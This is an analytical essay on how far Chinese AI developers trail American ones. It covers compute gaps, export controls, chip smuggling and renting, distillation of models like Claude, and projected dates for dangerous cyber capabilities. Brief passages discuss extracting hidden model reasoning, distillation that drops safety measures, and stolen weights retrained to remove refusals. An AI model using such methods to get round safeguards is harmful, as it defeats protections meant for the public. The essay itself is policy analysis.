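The Institute for Progress concluded from how capabilities have risen with compute that a 16-fold compute advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. In the formula, that corresponds to growth of about 13-fold a year, close to the right-hand column. The measured lag is nearer seven months, and much of the difference may be explained by Chinese developers training their models on the outputs of American ones.

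The formula estimates when the follower will reach the leader's present level, regardless of the leader's later progress. It therefore suits a danger threshold, which is fixed. If an American model crosses a threshold today, the formula gives a rough date for when a Chinese model will cross it.

Predicting when China would take the lead requires a different formula. If the leader's compute grows by a factor of h each year, the follower catches up after ln(R) / ln(g/h) years. With a 16-fold gap (R = 16), fivefold yearly growth for the follower (g = 5) and fourfold for the leader (h = 4), that takes more than 12 years. If both grow equally fast, the follower never catches up, but it still crosses each threshold a fixed number of months after the leader.

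The follower's growth rate is also uncertain, and a shortage of chips would lower it. If Chinese hardware only doubled each year while algorithms still tripled its effect, g would be six. China would then take about 19 months, instead of 12, to close a 16-fold gap.

Chinese developers might make up for having less compute by finding better algorithms, but Epoch AI thinks it more likely that the companies with more compute will find new algorithms faster. Developers need compute to test whether an idea works on a large model, and some inventions help more as models grow. The companies with the most compute also developed many of the biggest advances, including reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Epoch does accept that scarcity pushes Chinese developers to be efficient, and DeepSeek has produced some notable inventions.

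DeepSeek's reputation for doing a lot with very little is also based partly on a misleading cost estimate. Early reports said its R1 model cost $6 million. According to the AI Futures Project, later analysis suggested the cost was closer to $1.6 billion, and DeepSeek had bought many of its chips just before the export controls took effect.

### Could China pool its chips?

Many companies share each country's chips, so a state might get around a national shortage by giving most of them to one project. Barath Harithas argues in the CSIS paper that such concentration matters more than the national totals, because China only needs one developer with enough compute to match the Americans.

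The largest American training runs Harithas describes used about 100,000 chips, at xAI's data centre in Memphis. That is about 2% of the 4.6 million chips in his estimate for China. A cluster of 500,000 would need only 11%, or rather more to make up for the weaker chips. Harithas thinks China can probably match the 100,000 already and might keep up for some time as American clusters grow.

In a scenario from the AI Futures Project, China begins concentrating its chips in 2026 and puts 10% of the world's compute into a single national effort. American compute stays split among projects, so the leading one has 15% to 20%. The relevant ratio therefore falls from five to one to between 1.5 and two to one. With hardware growing fivefold a year, the formula gives a delay of only three to five months.

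There is little public sign that China is doing this. Its leading developers still compete with each other, and its main programme for sharing compute is small. That programme, the National Unified Computing Power Network, was launched in 2022 and is meant to work somewhat like an electricity grid. Its target for 2025 was 300 exaflops, a measure of calculations per second. At the speed CSIS assumes for Nvidia's H100 chip, this equals about 75,000 H100s, which is fewer chips than there are in Memphis.

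Harithas suspects the modest target may be deliberate. He suggests that China could hide the electricity use of a large cluster inside an industrial site such as an aluminium smelter, and that the United States might learn of major advances one to two years late. He gives no evidence of such a cluster, but if he is right about the secrecy, we can't infer much from the lack of evidence.

Even if Chinese companies pooled all their advanced chips, they might still have fewer than a single American company. *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* (Hindustan Times, October 2026) reports that each of America's tech giants has more advanced chips than all its Chinese competitors combined. The American companies also use chips for services such as search and cloud computing, so their AI projects are not necessarily larger than one China could build.

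A bigger problem with the pooling argument is that a developer needs compute for much more than one training run. Most of the compute AI companies buy goes to experiments, according to Epoch AI. Even MiniMax and Z.ai, two of the smaller Chinese developers, spend much more on experiments than on their final runs, although they can learn from what others have tried. A state could collect enough chips to repeat the largest American run and still not know how best to use them.

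Additional compute brings diminishing returns in research. Parrack estimates that an American developer with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart might do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, which is roughly the square root of the compute advantage. This is still a large difference if it lasts several years.

A country's total computing power matters most for running systems at scale. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Lennart Heim, who worked on compute at RAND, compares this to manufacturing, where a company with few production lines can still make a flagship product, but not in large numbers.

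Heim also predicted that Chinese models would match American ones during 2025. They did not, at least on Epoch's index, but his point about scale doesn't depend on that forecast.

Parrack makes a similar point with a hypothetical in which the United States has nine units of compute and China has one. If China spends half of its unit on research and one American developer matches it, the United States has 8.5 units left for running AI and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to one. If four American developers each matched China's research, the ratio would fall only to 14 to one.

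China's shortage of computing power is more reassuring about some dangers than others. Pooling what it has could be enough for misuse, which requires only one trained model. The shortage would matter much more for a decisive military advantage, which would require running AI on a huge scale.

### Chips made in China

China makes very little of the compute it uses. David Feith, in a paper for the Hudson Institute, cites Institute for Progress estimates for 2026, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's B300 chip. American production comes to about 6.89 million and Huawei's to between 62,000 and 160,000, which makes the American figure 43 to 111 times as large. (American companies design these chips, but almost all advanced chips come from factories in Taiwan.)

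This gap is much wider than the nine-to-one gap in total compute, because China has imported and rented so much of its computing power. If it had to rely entirely on its own production, the gap in total compute would gradually move towards 50 to one or more. At 50 to one, the formula gives a delay of 17 months with 15-fold growth and 29 months with fivefold growth. That is an extreme case, since the chips China already has will keep working for years.

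One bottleneck is lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. The American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, uses older machines, which need several passes to print a fine pattern. This method produced 7-nanometre chips in 2022, which surprised many experts, but fewer of the chips are usable and they perform worse.

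The other bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor very quickly. China cannot make enough of it, and American rules have banned its sale to China since December 2024. According to 80,000 Hours, only about 16% of the AI chips Huawei is making this year use Chinese memory. The rest use stockpiled or smuggled memory, or slower substitutes.

Even Huawei's chips have not been entirely Chinese. According to Heim, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about three million chip dies, the pieces of silicon that hold a chip's circuits, for a company secretly acting for Huawei. Together they provided about as much compute as a million H100s, which Heim notes is far more than even the highest estimates of chip smuggling at the time.

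China is trying to remove these bottlenecks. Chan told Congress that China wants to localise nearly every major part of the chip supply chain. Huawei reportedly has a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine and, according to CSIS, aimed for volume manufacturing by 2027. The AI Futures Project expects significant domestic production in the early 2030s if the United States enforces its controls poorly, and in the late 2030s if it enforces them well and extends them to key equipment.

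### Buying, smuggling and renting

According to 80,000 Hours, American chips will provide about two-thirds of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally. Nvidia used to sell them versions modified to stay just within the export limits, and this year the companies bought more than a million graphics cards meant mainly for gaming and design.

In January 2026 the US government also approved sales of the H200, a much stronger chip. According to TIME, the Center for a New American Security calculated that this could bring in more than twice as many chips as Chinese manufacturers would produce that year. But Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying them, to protect its own chip industry. This weakens the claim that China will do whatever it takes to win, since its government turned down compute that its developers needed.

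Smuggling adds to China's supply of advanced chips, though outsiders can't measure it well. In one case, a smuggling network replaced the labels on advanced Nvidia chips with those of an invented brand, and moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth. Enforcement can work. After Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

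The largest channel is renting time on chips that someone else owns. In October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, barred the export of advanced chips to other countries if they were for a company headquartered in China. The rule did not expressly cover Chinese companies renting chips. Data centres in Southeast Asia grew quickly to meet the demand for rentals, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains.

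In 2025 four engineers from a Chinese company flew from Beijing to Malaysia to train an AI model on about 300 rented servers. They brought the training data in suitcases full of hard drives, because sending it over the internet could have taken months, and planned to fly home with the finished model.

### The rule of November 2026

The United States moved to close this channel on 19 November 2026. Under the new rule, suppliers need a licence to provide chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of compute. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation that puts the limit at about 750 H100s. That is less than 1% of the cluster in Memphis.

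The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if a data centre starts renting them out in this way, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, with an exception for some American companies.

Some renting will probably continue. The government may grant licences. The limit applies to a single data centre or a group that shares work, so a Chinese company could rent smaller amounts in several unconnected places. That would help it serve customers or run small experiments, but it would be a poor way to train a frontier model.

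Early reports suggest that the rule is having an effect. According to Tom's Hardware, Z.ai has allegedly delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips, and Asian data centres have spare capacity. DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's chips. It is too early to conclude much, though. Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), so the full effect may not appear until after mid-February 2027.

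Epoch AI thinks the compute gap is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years. It is less sure about the period after that, because the outcome depends on export controls, smuggling and how much Beijing invests. Harithas expects China's mixture of modified, smuggled and domestic chips to stop being enough once a single frontier model needs millions of chips, perhaps by 2030. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* is more sceptical that the US advantage will last in the long run, and criticises the belief in Washington that the United States can lock it in.

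### Electricity, talent and data

People often point to other resources that might make up for China's lack of chips, the most impressive of which is electricity. China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, ten times as much as the United States, according to SAN's *The US is winning the AI race*.

Qian replies that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity and that power is useless for AI without chips and memory. Cheap electricity does help China run less efficient chips. She also points out that China has less electricity per person, but this seems less relevant because data centres need spare power on the grid. Electricity may matter more as a limit on the United States, because the leader's compute will grow more slowly if American companies can't power their new chips.

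China has a stronger case on talent. More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, judging by papers at the field's main conference, but many of them work in America. Qian cites a study of 100 such researchers who were at American institutions in 2019, of whom 87 were still at one in 2025. DeepSeek had only a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. A shortage of compute also makes Chinese companies less attractive to researchers who want to test new ideas. China's position could improve, since Stanford's AI Index found that migration of AI talent to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017.

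The AI Futures Project concludes that a Chinese talent advantage of two to four times would barely matter, because compute limits how much extra researchers can help. In its model, multiplying the research workforce by 1,000, with every new worker as good as the best humans, speeds up progress only 25 times. The conclusion seems too dismissive, since four times the talent would almost double the speed of research if the same relationship held at smaller scales. A better reason to discount a talent advantage is that Chinese developers don't have four times the talent at present.

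Data is the weakest of the three arguments. Chinese and American developers start by training on much the same internet text, and only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese. Large Chinese platforms such as WeChat keep outside companies from collecting what their users write. Raw text also matters less now that developers put more of their compute into post-training, which requires specialised examples and tasks. According to Qian, China's industry for producing these is still at a very early stage.

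## How much of China's progress depends on American models?

Chinese developers probably owe several months of their progress to American models, though nobody has measured this directly. The best-known estimate, from the Institute for Progress, is six and a half months, but the evidence is consistent with about three to eight. Most Chinese companies could eventually manage without American models, but they would probably fall further behind while they adjusted.

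If China relies on American advances, it can't simply keep up its pace without them. ChinaTalk describes China as about seven months behind now, and seven months plus X behind if it had no American advances to follow. The larger X is, the more American companies contribute to the Chinese speed that people cite as a reason to race.

### Four ways to follow cheaply

ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who rides close behind another and meets less wind. The best-known way for a developer to benefit from following others is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

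Followers can also copy methods that the leader has already proved. Knowing that a method works saves them a lot of time they would otherwise spend on ideas that fail. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several developers had their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about a tenth of the training compute that o1 did, although its figure for o1 is a guess. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

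The third way is to wait for prices to fall. The leading companies pay a premium for new datasets and training environments, which are sets of automatically graded practice tasks. According to ChinaTalk, suppliers often sell the same material to more buyers some months later, at a far lower price. The fourth way is theft, which could have a much more sudden effect than the others.

Epoch AI doubts that copied methods alone could make up for a tenfold gap in compute. Even if a follower understood a new method on the day of its release, it would still have to train a new model, which might take three months, while the leader kept improving. Working out which details matter takes longer still. American researchers also learn from Chinese papers and open-weight Chinese models, and a method that helps both sides equally does not narrow the gap.

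### How distillation transfers a skill

The original technique, which Google researchers published in 2015, uses more information than a chatbot's customers normally see. Before a language model writes each word, it assigns a probability to every word it could write. If the teacher model gives "Canberra" 90% and "Sydney" 8%, the student learns to reproduce both numbers. Training makes this quantity as small as possible, added up over all possible words w:

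−Σ p_teacher(w) × log p_student(w)

Companies that sell access to their models don't reveal the full set of probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. A rival instead collects the model's answers and trains on them as ordinary text, so its own model learns only from the words that were chosen. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that "synthetic data" would be a better name for this than "distillation".

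A stronger model's answers are valuable because discovering them independently takes a lot of computation. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to success. A model that solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts has to generate about 1,000 attempts to get one success to learn from. If training on worked solutions from a stronger model raises its success rate to one in ten, it needs only about ten attempts per success, and it can then keep improving through reinforcement learning.

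*Adversarial Distillation* (Center for a New American Security, 2026) describes two further uses for a strong model. The model can remove errors and duplicates from training data. It can also grade another model's work during reinforcement learning, which is useful when correctness is hard to check, as with a large program converted into another programming language.

Some skills transfer much better than others. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on the outputs of its own R1, and Epoch AI compared the results:

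| Model | Parameters in use at once | MATH | AIME (harder mathematics) | GPQA-Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 97% | 80% | 72% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 94% | 73% | 62% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 93% | 56% | 49% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 84% | 29% | 34% |

The smallest model kept most of R1's score on the easier mathematics test. It did only slightly better than guessing on the science questions, which offer four possible answers, probably because a small model can imitate a way of working through a problem but can't store many facts. Chinese developers also train very large models, so size limits them less, but a single test can still be misleading. Distillation saved several orders of magnitude of pre-training compute as measured by the mathematics test, but only a factor of several as measured by the science test.

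Programming suits distillation because a developer can test whether copied code works and then train its own model further on programming tasks. In ChinaTalk's view, coding is where Chinese companies have relied on American models most and where they are closest to matching them. This is worrying because hacking and AI research both consist largely of writing software. But Kimi K3's poor hacking results suggest that a model that is good at ordinary programming isn't automatically good at hacking.

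The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that distilling a model can reproduce its core capabilities without its safety measures.

### What Anthropic alleges

Nearly all the detailed figures come from Anthropic, which accuses Chinese companies of using Claude through fraudulent accounts. In February 2026 it reported over 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 accounts. The June figure below comes from Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026), and the September figures come from Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026).

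| Anthropic's disclosure | Company accused | Alleged exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 |
| February 2026 | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | Over 13 million |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | Nearly 29 million, April to June |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | Over 151 million, May to July |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 12 million in 14 days of July |

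The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping months, so they shouldn't be added. In all, the September report alleged that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, according to the Hindustan Times. That is more than ten times the February total, although part of the increase may come from better detection.

Anthropic also says Moonshot secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as Kimi's. If so, some people who were impressed by Kimi had been reading Claude's answers.

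Anthropic competes with these companies and wants Congress to make large-scale distillation illegal, and outsiders can't inspect the accounts. Its accusations do have some support, since OpenAI has made similar ones and Google has described such campaigns without naming the companies. On 8 September the FBI and two other American security agencies named six Chinese firms that they said had systematically mined American models since 2024.

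Several of China's leading developers deny that distillation explains their advances, according to Tom's Hardware. Heffernan (2026) reports in *United States vs China* that China's embassy called the accusations against Moonshot entirely unfounded. An essay from China's Fudan University, *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), defends distillation as a "widely accepted industry technique".

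American developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, and this is widely accepted. Academics often distil other people's models too. Anthropic complains that its competitors distilled its models in breach of its terms, using false accounts.

The alleged volumes are large enough to matter. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for the February campaigns, mostly MiniMax's. Epoch AI notes that about four billion tokens were enough to distil R1.

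Lambert thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would make a negligible difference to its next model, but by his own assumption they come to between 1.5 and four billion tokens, which is not obviously negligible. The token count may overstate their value, because DeepSeek used some of the exchanges to grade answers and produce censorship-friendly replies. DeepSeek's alleged use in July was about 80 times as large.

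### Where the six and a half months come from

The Institute for Progress expects a 16-fold advantage in compute to give the United States a 13-month lead over China. 80,000 Hours puts China's actual lag at six and a half months. The institute attributes the difference to distillation.

It is safer to read this last figure as the difference between the lag that compute predicts and the lag we observe (13 − 6.5 = 6.5), with distillation as one explanation among several. ChinaTalk reports that the institute calibrated the figure on evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with R1. That would make it independent of the observed lag, and the close agreement between the two would be impressive. But subtraction gives exactly the same figure, and the R1 experiments are consistent with many others.

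If the six-and-a-half-month figure is a remainder of this kind, it already includes everything else that helps China keep up, such as copied methods, cheaper data and clever engineering. ChinaTalk suspects that the full benefit of following is larger because distillation is only one channel, but adding the other channels to the figure would then count them twice.

The remainder also depends heavily on the numbers used to calculate it. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report for the same institute by Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), puts China's lag at about eight months, which would leave five months to explain. The compute ratio makes an even bigger difference. The next table takes the delays calculated earlier from compute and subtracts the seven-month average lag that Epoch AI measured.

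| American compute advantage | Months left to explain, with 15-fold yearly growth | Months left to explain, with fivefold yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 to 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 9 to 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 16 to 1 | 5 | 14 |

In the top left case, Chinese developers do slightly worse than their compute predicts, and distillation has nothing to explain.

A better way to check the institute's figure is to convert it into compute. In the earlier formula, the lag grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio, so halving the lag has the same effect as reducing the ratio to its square root, here from 16 to four. The institute's estimate therefore implies that distillation helps a Chinese developer about as much as having four times the compute.

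Epoch AI's estimate is consistent with this. It guesses, with little confidence, that distillation cuts the compute needed across a broad range of skills by a factor of several, but less than ten. One of its examples is Olmo 3, an open model that outperformed similar models after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of the method, so Epoch treats six as an upper bound on the saving from distillation in that case. At the growth rate implied by the institute's 13 months, doubling compute is worth about three months and multiplying it by six is worth about eight. Epoch also relied partly on the R1 experiments, so its estimate supports the institute's figure but doesn't independently confirm it.

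Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, makes a similar estimate in the Hindustan Times. He thinks the three-to-six-month gap could almost double without distillation.

A different explanation is that matching an existing capability takes much less compute each year, whether or not anyone distils. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, claims that the compute needed falls by a factor of up to 60 a year, though some of its data suggest 16 to 26 and commenters dispute the method. If the factor is 16 and hardware grows fivefold a year, the formula predicts a lag of just under eight months for a 16-fold gap, close to what Epoch observes. However, distilled models can make this kind of progress look faster, so the explanation doesn't rule out distillation.

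### Could Chinese developers manage without it?

There is a good argument that distillation is not the main driver of Chinese progress. Training on another model's answers mostly gives a model a start, while the big gains in reasoning come from reinforcement learning, where the model has to learn from its own attempts. Another model's attempts are a poor substitute because they contain steps the model being trained would not have taken. Lambert adds that generating a model's own attempts uses most of the compute in reinforcement learning, so a developer that copies answers still needs that compute. He considers the Chinese companies' systems for this kind of training excellent.

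DeepSeek has also shown that a model can learn to reason without starting from copied reasoning. While developing R1, it trained one version by reinforcement learning alone, starting from a model that had only been through pre-training. This worked, though the method was less efficient and the results were rougher.

CNAS gives two reasons why copying may also help with the later stage. A model with a better start solves more of its practice problems and so learns from harder ones, and a strong American model can grade its answers. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude for this kind of grading.

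Chinese companies could replace some of the American answers by paying experts to write solutions, as American companies already do. They would struggle to find suppliers now because China's data industry is young. Interconnected, a technology newsletter whose author visited most of the leading Chinese developers, argues that a mature data industry will develop if there is demand, since it is far easier to build than a chip industry. On this view, losing access to distillation would be a temporary setback.

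Interconnected also argued that independent companies such as Moonshot need distillation more than the AI divisions of large technology firms, which have plenty of data from their other businesses. Anthropic has since accused Alibaba, one of those large firms, of the biggest distillation campaign of all. The allegation weakens the argument, although Alibaba may have used Claude out of convenience rather than need.

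ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, provides the closest thing to a real test. In July its founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a report that he wanted to avoid angering the White House. Zhang also reportedly told staff that copying Claude could keep closing the gap but would make it hard to surpass the leader. He acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind because of the ban. This is good evidence that distillation helps even a rich company, though he didn't say how many months it saves.

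Most independent experts consider distillation useful but not decisive. Lambert thought the February data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, but he wouldn't call it crucial or say that its effect could easily be measured in months. He also pointed out that a teacher model's answers sometimes make the student model worse, so using them well takes research. Helen Toner, who leads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, told senators that distillation was unlikely to be the primary reason Chinese companies can follow so quickly (Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). Chan said that it doesn't fully explain China's progress.

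CNAS is more alarmed, and argues that distillation would be a "remarkable strategic error" for companies in such a competitive market if it weren't helping them. That is reasonable, but distillation can be worthwhile even if it saves only a few weeks. CNAS accepts that nobody can yet measure the effect. A proper experiment would train the same Chinese model twice, with and without data from American models, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that outsiders don't have.

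Zhang's worry about never overtaking the leader may be too pessimistic. Lambert notes that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once better than its larger Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled Opus into it so well. A distilled model can surpass the model it learned from if its developer adds good training of its own. Still, some researchers at Chinese companies told the Hindustan Times that a company that has always copied may lack the systems it would need for recursive self-improvement.

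### The defences of autumn 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have made distillation much harder since August. Both now hide their models' full reasoning, which is what Chinese researchers most want, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use*. Both companies also use automated systems to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic charges for suspicious requests even when Claude refuses them.

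Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. It expects to lose perhaps 5% to 7% of its revenue as a result. OpenAI reports that its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

These figures measure how much data the distillers lost, but Chinese models may lose much less capability. If the distillers would otherwise have collected another 180 million messages in five months, a 90% cut would leave 18 million, slightly more than the total that alarmed Anthropic in February. A 99% cut would leave 1.8 million. Anthropic also expects attackers to find ways around the measures.

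Hiding a model's reasoning also protects some skills better than others. A mathematical answer may be a single number, from which a rival can learn almost nothing, but a customer who pays for a program has to receive the code. Chinese developers still have the data they gathered before the autumn. Once one of them has built a skill into an open-weight model, the others can distil it from that model.

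The new defences may already be having an effect. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is having difficulty with the hidden reasoning. But the new limits on rented chips arrived in the same season, so if China's lag grows, that won't show which measure caused it. Comparing companies might help, because the defences should hurt heavy users of Claude more than ByteDance, while a shortage of rented chips could hurt ByteDance as well.

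### Stolen models and stolen methods

Distillation can speed up only parts of a developer's work. A thief who copied a model's weights would have the finished model, and China's lag could disappear in a day. If the American company hadn't yet released the model, the thief would have a better model than the company's customers had.

Toner estimates that the weights of a leading model fill several terabytes, which makes them difficult but not impossible to smuggle out over a network. A project that stole them would save months of research and tens or hundreds of millions of dollars in training costs. It could also alter the model freely, for instance by training away its refusals, and read the full word probabilities, which would allow it to use the original, more informative kind of distillation.

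A thief would still need enough chips to run a stolen American model, and wouldn't automatically know how to build the next one. It would start to fall further behind again as the American company moved on, unless the stolen model was good enough to speed up the thief's own research. The lag hardly matters for misuse, because one capable model is enough.

Methods are much easier to steal than weights. Toner says a valuable training secret may fit into a single sentence, and researchers carry such secrets with them when they change jobs. In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 an American court convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, of stealing confidential information from Google, much of it about AI chips. A few months later, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training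 data to leading American developers.

None of these cases involved the weights of a frontier model, but security experts aren't much reassured by that. Toner cites RAND's 2024 assessment, *Securing AI Model Weights*, which found many areas where the leading developers could improve their security immediately, but concluded that resisting more sophisticated attackers would take large investments over a longer period. That assessment is two years old, and CNAS says that American companies have invested heavily in protecting their weights. Yet in August 2026 Fist and colleagues were still urging the government to agree on security guidelines for model weights and test them in a government facility.

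The average lag of seven months comes from a period with no publicly known Chinese theft of a frontier model, so it is a poor guide to how much warning the United States would have if China stole one.

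## When would China reach the next thresholds, and would an American slowdown change the date?

If both countries continue at their present pace, a Chinese model will probably reach OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks during 2027, and spring or later is more likely than January. An American slowdown would not bring that date forward, because an American model has already passed the level. For dangerous capability levels that no model has reached yet, a slowdown could delay both countries or let China get there first. The outcome depends mostly on how fast China can progress with fewer American advances to copy.

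### If both countries carry on

OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra had met the Critical level. The simplest projection adds China's lag to that date. These dates are arithmetic, not anyone's forecast:

| Assumed lag | Source of the assumption | Chinese model at the Critical level |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Lowest recent estimates | January 2027 |
| 7 months | Epoch AI's average since 2023 | April 2027 |
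| 8 months | CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 | May 2027 |
| 9 months | Tom's Hardware, if the lag grows | June 2027 |
| 13 to 14 months | ChinaTalk, if China could not follow American advances | October to November 2027 |

The same method would have worked for the High level. OpenAI first treated a model as High on 5 February 2026, and Kimi K3, which came close to that level, appeared just over five months later.

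But the lag in a single skill may differ from the general lag. Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking than its general scores suggested. To reach Critical, Chinese developers have to match the jump in hacking that American models made in April 2026. That could take longer than the average lag if they learn mostly from models that refuse to help with cyberattacks. It could be faster if they train for hacking directly, since they can check automatically whether an attack works. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag in cyber skills alone, six to seven months, gives a date of March or April 2027.

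Progress since April suggests that China is taking a while to make the jump. About seven months after Anthropic released Mythos Preview, 80,000 Hours still thought an equally good Chinese model was months away. In June Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable in early 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Tang Jie, who runs Z.ai, replied that it "won't take that long".

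News about the Chinese companies also supports the later dates. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but new American limits on rented chips could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). A person familiar with Moonshot told reporters that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power. Kyle Chan told VOA that defences against distillation would first affect updates to existing models, while the chip limits would have a major effect on the large pre-training runs behind flagship models.

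Losing rented and smuggled chips might delay China as a whole by only a few months. The Institute for Progress estimates that rented overseas chips provide nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another fifth. Losing the rented chips would leave China with 75% of its compute, which adds one to two months to the delay under the earlier formula for converting compute into time. Losing both would leave 55% and add roughly three to four and a half months. The effect could vary greatly between companies. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance probably have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, while Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai have fewer in reserve.

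A Chinese model could also reach the Critical level without being available for public download. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes a scenario in which Beijing responds to a powerful domestic model by checking later ones for cyber capabilities before release. Another scenario resembles Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview. In either case, the Chinese state might have the capability earlier than public tests suggest, and criminals might get it later.

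Anthropic's threshold for AI research, which the company declared it had met on 10 November 2026, is much harder to project. Adding four to eight months gives March to July 2027, and adding 13 to 14 gives December 2027 or January 2028. However, the threshold depends on how much AI speeds up a company's research, and a Chinese developer with an equally capable model but fewer chips might get a smaller speed-up.

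### Two forecasts for 2028

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) describes two possible futures. In one, the United States closes the gaps in its export controls and disrupts distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, and China matches that year's best American models in 2029 or 2030. In the other, the United States leaves the gaps open or loosens the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic thinks China might then gain an overall advantage by adopting slightly weaker models faster in its economy and armed forces.

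The lower half of the 12-to-24-month range fits the compute figures better than the upper half. Anthropic cites a study in which tighter controls would give America about 11 times China's compute. By the earlier formula, that means a delay of 11 months if China's effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and 18 months if it grows fivefold. For a 24-month delay, America would need 25 times China's compute at the slower growth rate and 225 times at the faster.

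Anthropic thinks more compute will also bring better algorithms, increasingly with AI's help, which would make the lead longer than chips alone would. But the paper doesn't estimate how many months this would add.

Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it competes with Chinese developers and the paper recommends policies that would hold them back. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American technology companies have used fear of China to argue for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Still, the forecast of a 12-to-24-month lead was conditional, and the United States has since met part of the condition by restricting rented chips. If Chinese models are still only six months behind at the end of 2027, Anthropic will probably have been wrong about how much these measures would help.

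The AI Futures Project predicted a much smaller American lead, with China three to six months behind through 2028 in its scenario. The group assumes that the United States enforces its controls poorly and that China pools most of its chips while American chips stay scattered. It calls these assumptions conservative because changing any of them would widen the lead. Its forecast and Anthropic's can both be reasonable because they assume different American policies.

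The group says it worries most about misaligned AI and would prefer the United States and China to agree on rules. It doesn't sell AI models, but it wants the United States to slow down, and a slowdown is easier to defend if the American lead is secure.

The group's confidence in America depends heavily on timing. It expected the crucial period, when AI starts improving itself very quickly, to come in 2027 and 2028, before China could make enough advanced chips. If that period comes in the 2030s instead, the group thinks China will be in a strong position. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a reason: a later period of rapid progress would probably depend more on making chips, and China might expand industrial production faster than America.

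The group's members no longer agree that the crucial period will come so soon. In *How to pace the US frontier*, which AI Futures Project published in August 2026, their median dates for a milestone called Automated Coder range from 2027 to 2030. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than give up AI. The later dates leave China more time to build its own chips.

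China may not be trying to close the gap by 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese plan to spend about ten years catching up in chip production. Until then, China would accept models one or two years behind America's and try to win by using them more widely, for example in robots and drones. If that is right, projections that assume China is doing everything it can to reach the frontier are too early.

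### How self-improvement could stretch a lag

A lag of seven months could become a very large difference in capability if AI starts to speed up its own development. Suppose China stays exactly seven months behind, and count progress in months at today's American speed. The difference between the two countries then depends on how fast the leader is moving:

| American speed of progress | Progress America makes in seven months |
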